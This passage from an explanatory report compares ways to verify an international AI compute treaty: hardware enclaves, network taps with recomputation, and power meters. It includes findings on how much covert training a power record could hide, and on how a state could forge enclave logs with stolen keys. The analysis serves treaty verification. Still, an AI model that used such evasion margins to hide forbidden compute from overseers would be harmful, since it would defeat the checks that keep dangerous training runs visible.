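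To find secret work inside the boundary, A would need the memory challenges and power meters discussed with the Oxford plan, but new results suggest that power meters could miss much of it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on NVIDIA's A100 GPUs to calculate how much hidden computing a power record can't rule out. In the worst case it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the record set no effective limit. A schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work could hide at least 41%.

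If A could also recompute the declared work under the observed conditions, the limit fell considerably, to 5.9% in the most favourable case. In a 10,000-GPU data centre, that would still be equivalent to 590 GPUs, which would reach MIRI's proposed threshold in about 20 days at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. The result for A100s may not carry over exactly to a whole data centre of newer chips, but it suggests that taps and power meters together could miss a run that the treaty forbids.

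### Taps compared with enclaves

| | Enclaves | Taps and recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Chips are on sale, but their resistance to a state is doubtful | Existing parts, but nobody has built the full system |
| Cost | Often a few per cent of speed, sometimes much more | Target below 10% and ideally below 1% of the hardware's price, with guards extra |
| B's secrets | Stay on chips in B's building | Stay in B's building, but A's computers process samples |
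| A's secret tests | Run on B's hardware | B's cluster has to run them too |
| Manufacturers | Both states rely on the chip's maker | Each state relies on its own suppliers |

Enclaves would be faster to deploy than the taps. Petrie and Aarne consider them relatively fast, while Scher and Thiergart estimate one to four years and say that new chips may be necessary. Cankaya wants the taps to be deployable in weeks or months, but that assumes a finished and tested design. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trades, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Testing it against state-level attackers and agreeing on the guards would probably take much longer.

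The MIRI design protects B's secrets better than the Oxford plan's neutral data centre does, because B's records never leave its own building. It protects A's secrets less well. The clusters can confirm each other's verdicts only if they all run the same tests, so A's secret questions would have to be loaded onto B's cluster. The room's isolation might keep the questions from B's staff, but B owns the building and can also monitor the link through which A sends its requests. A neutral site is safer if A's questions have to stay secret.

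The biggest advantage of the MIRI design is that neither state has to trust a manufacturer under the other's influence. But by Cankaya's standard, a state can trust a chip only if it was made at home. Few countries can make advanced processors, although the small device that compares results needs a much simpler chip. A state with no chip industry would have to trust an ally's chips.

Enclaves could still be useful as one layer. Cankaya objects to relying solely on a chip's signing key, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats on-chip functions and network taps as separate layers that can support each other. The agreed program could run in a confidential virtual machine and sign a log of the batches and settings needed for recomputation. A would then check the log against the tapped traffic. If B forged the log, it would also have to make the recomputed results match.

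An enclave could also report on work that the taps don't capture, such as whether all eight GPUs in a server belong to the agreed virtual machine. A would have less reason to believe this report, because B could forge it with a stolen key and A could not check it against the traffic. Enclaves would also protect users' data from hackers and dishonest employees. But A should not release a secret to an enclave if B could obtain that secret with a forged report.
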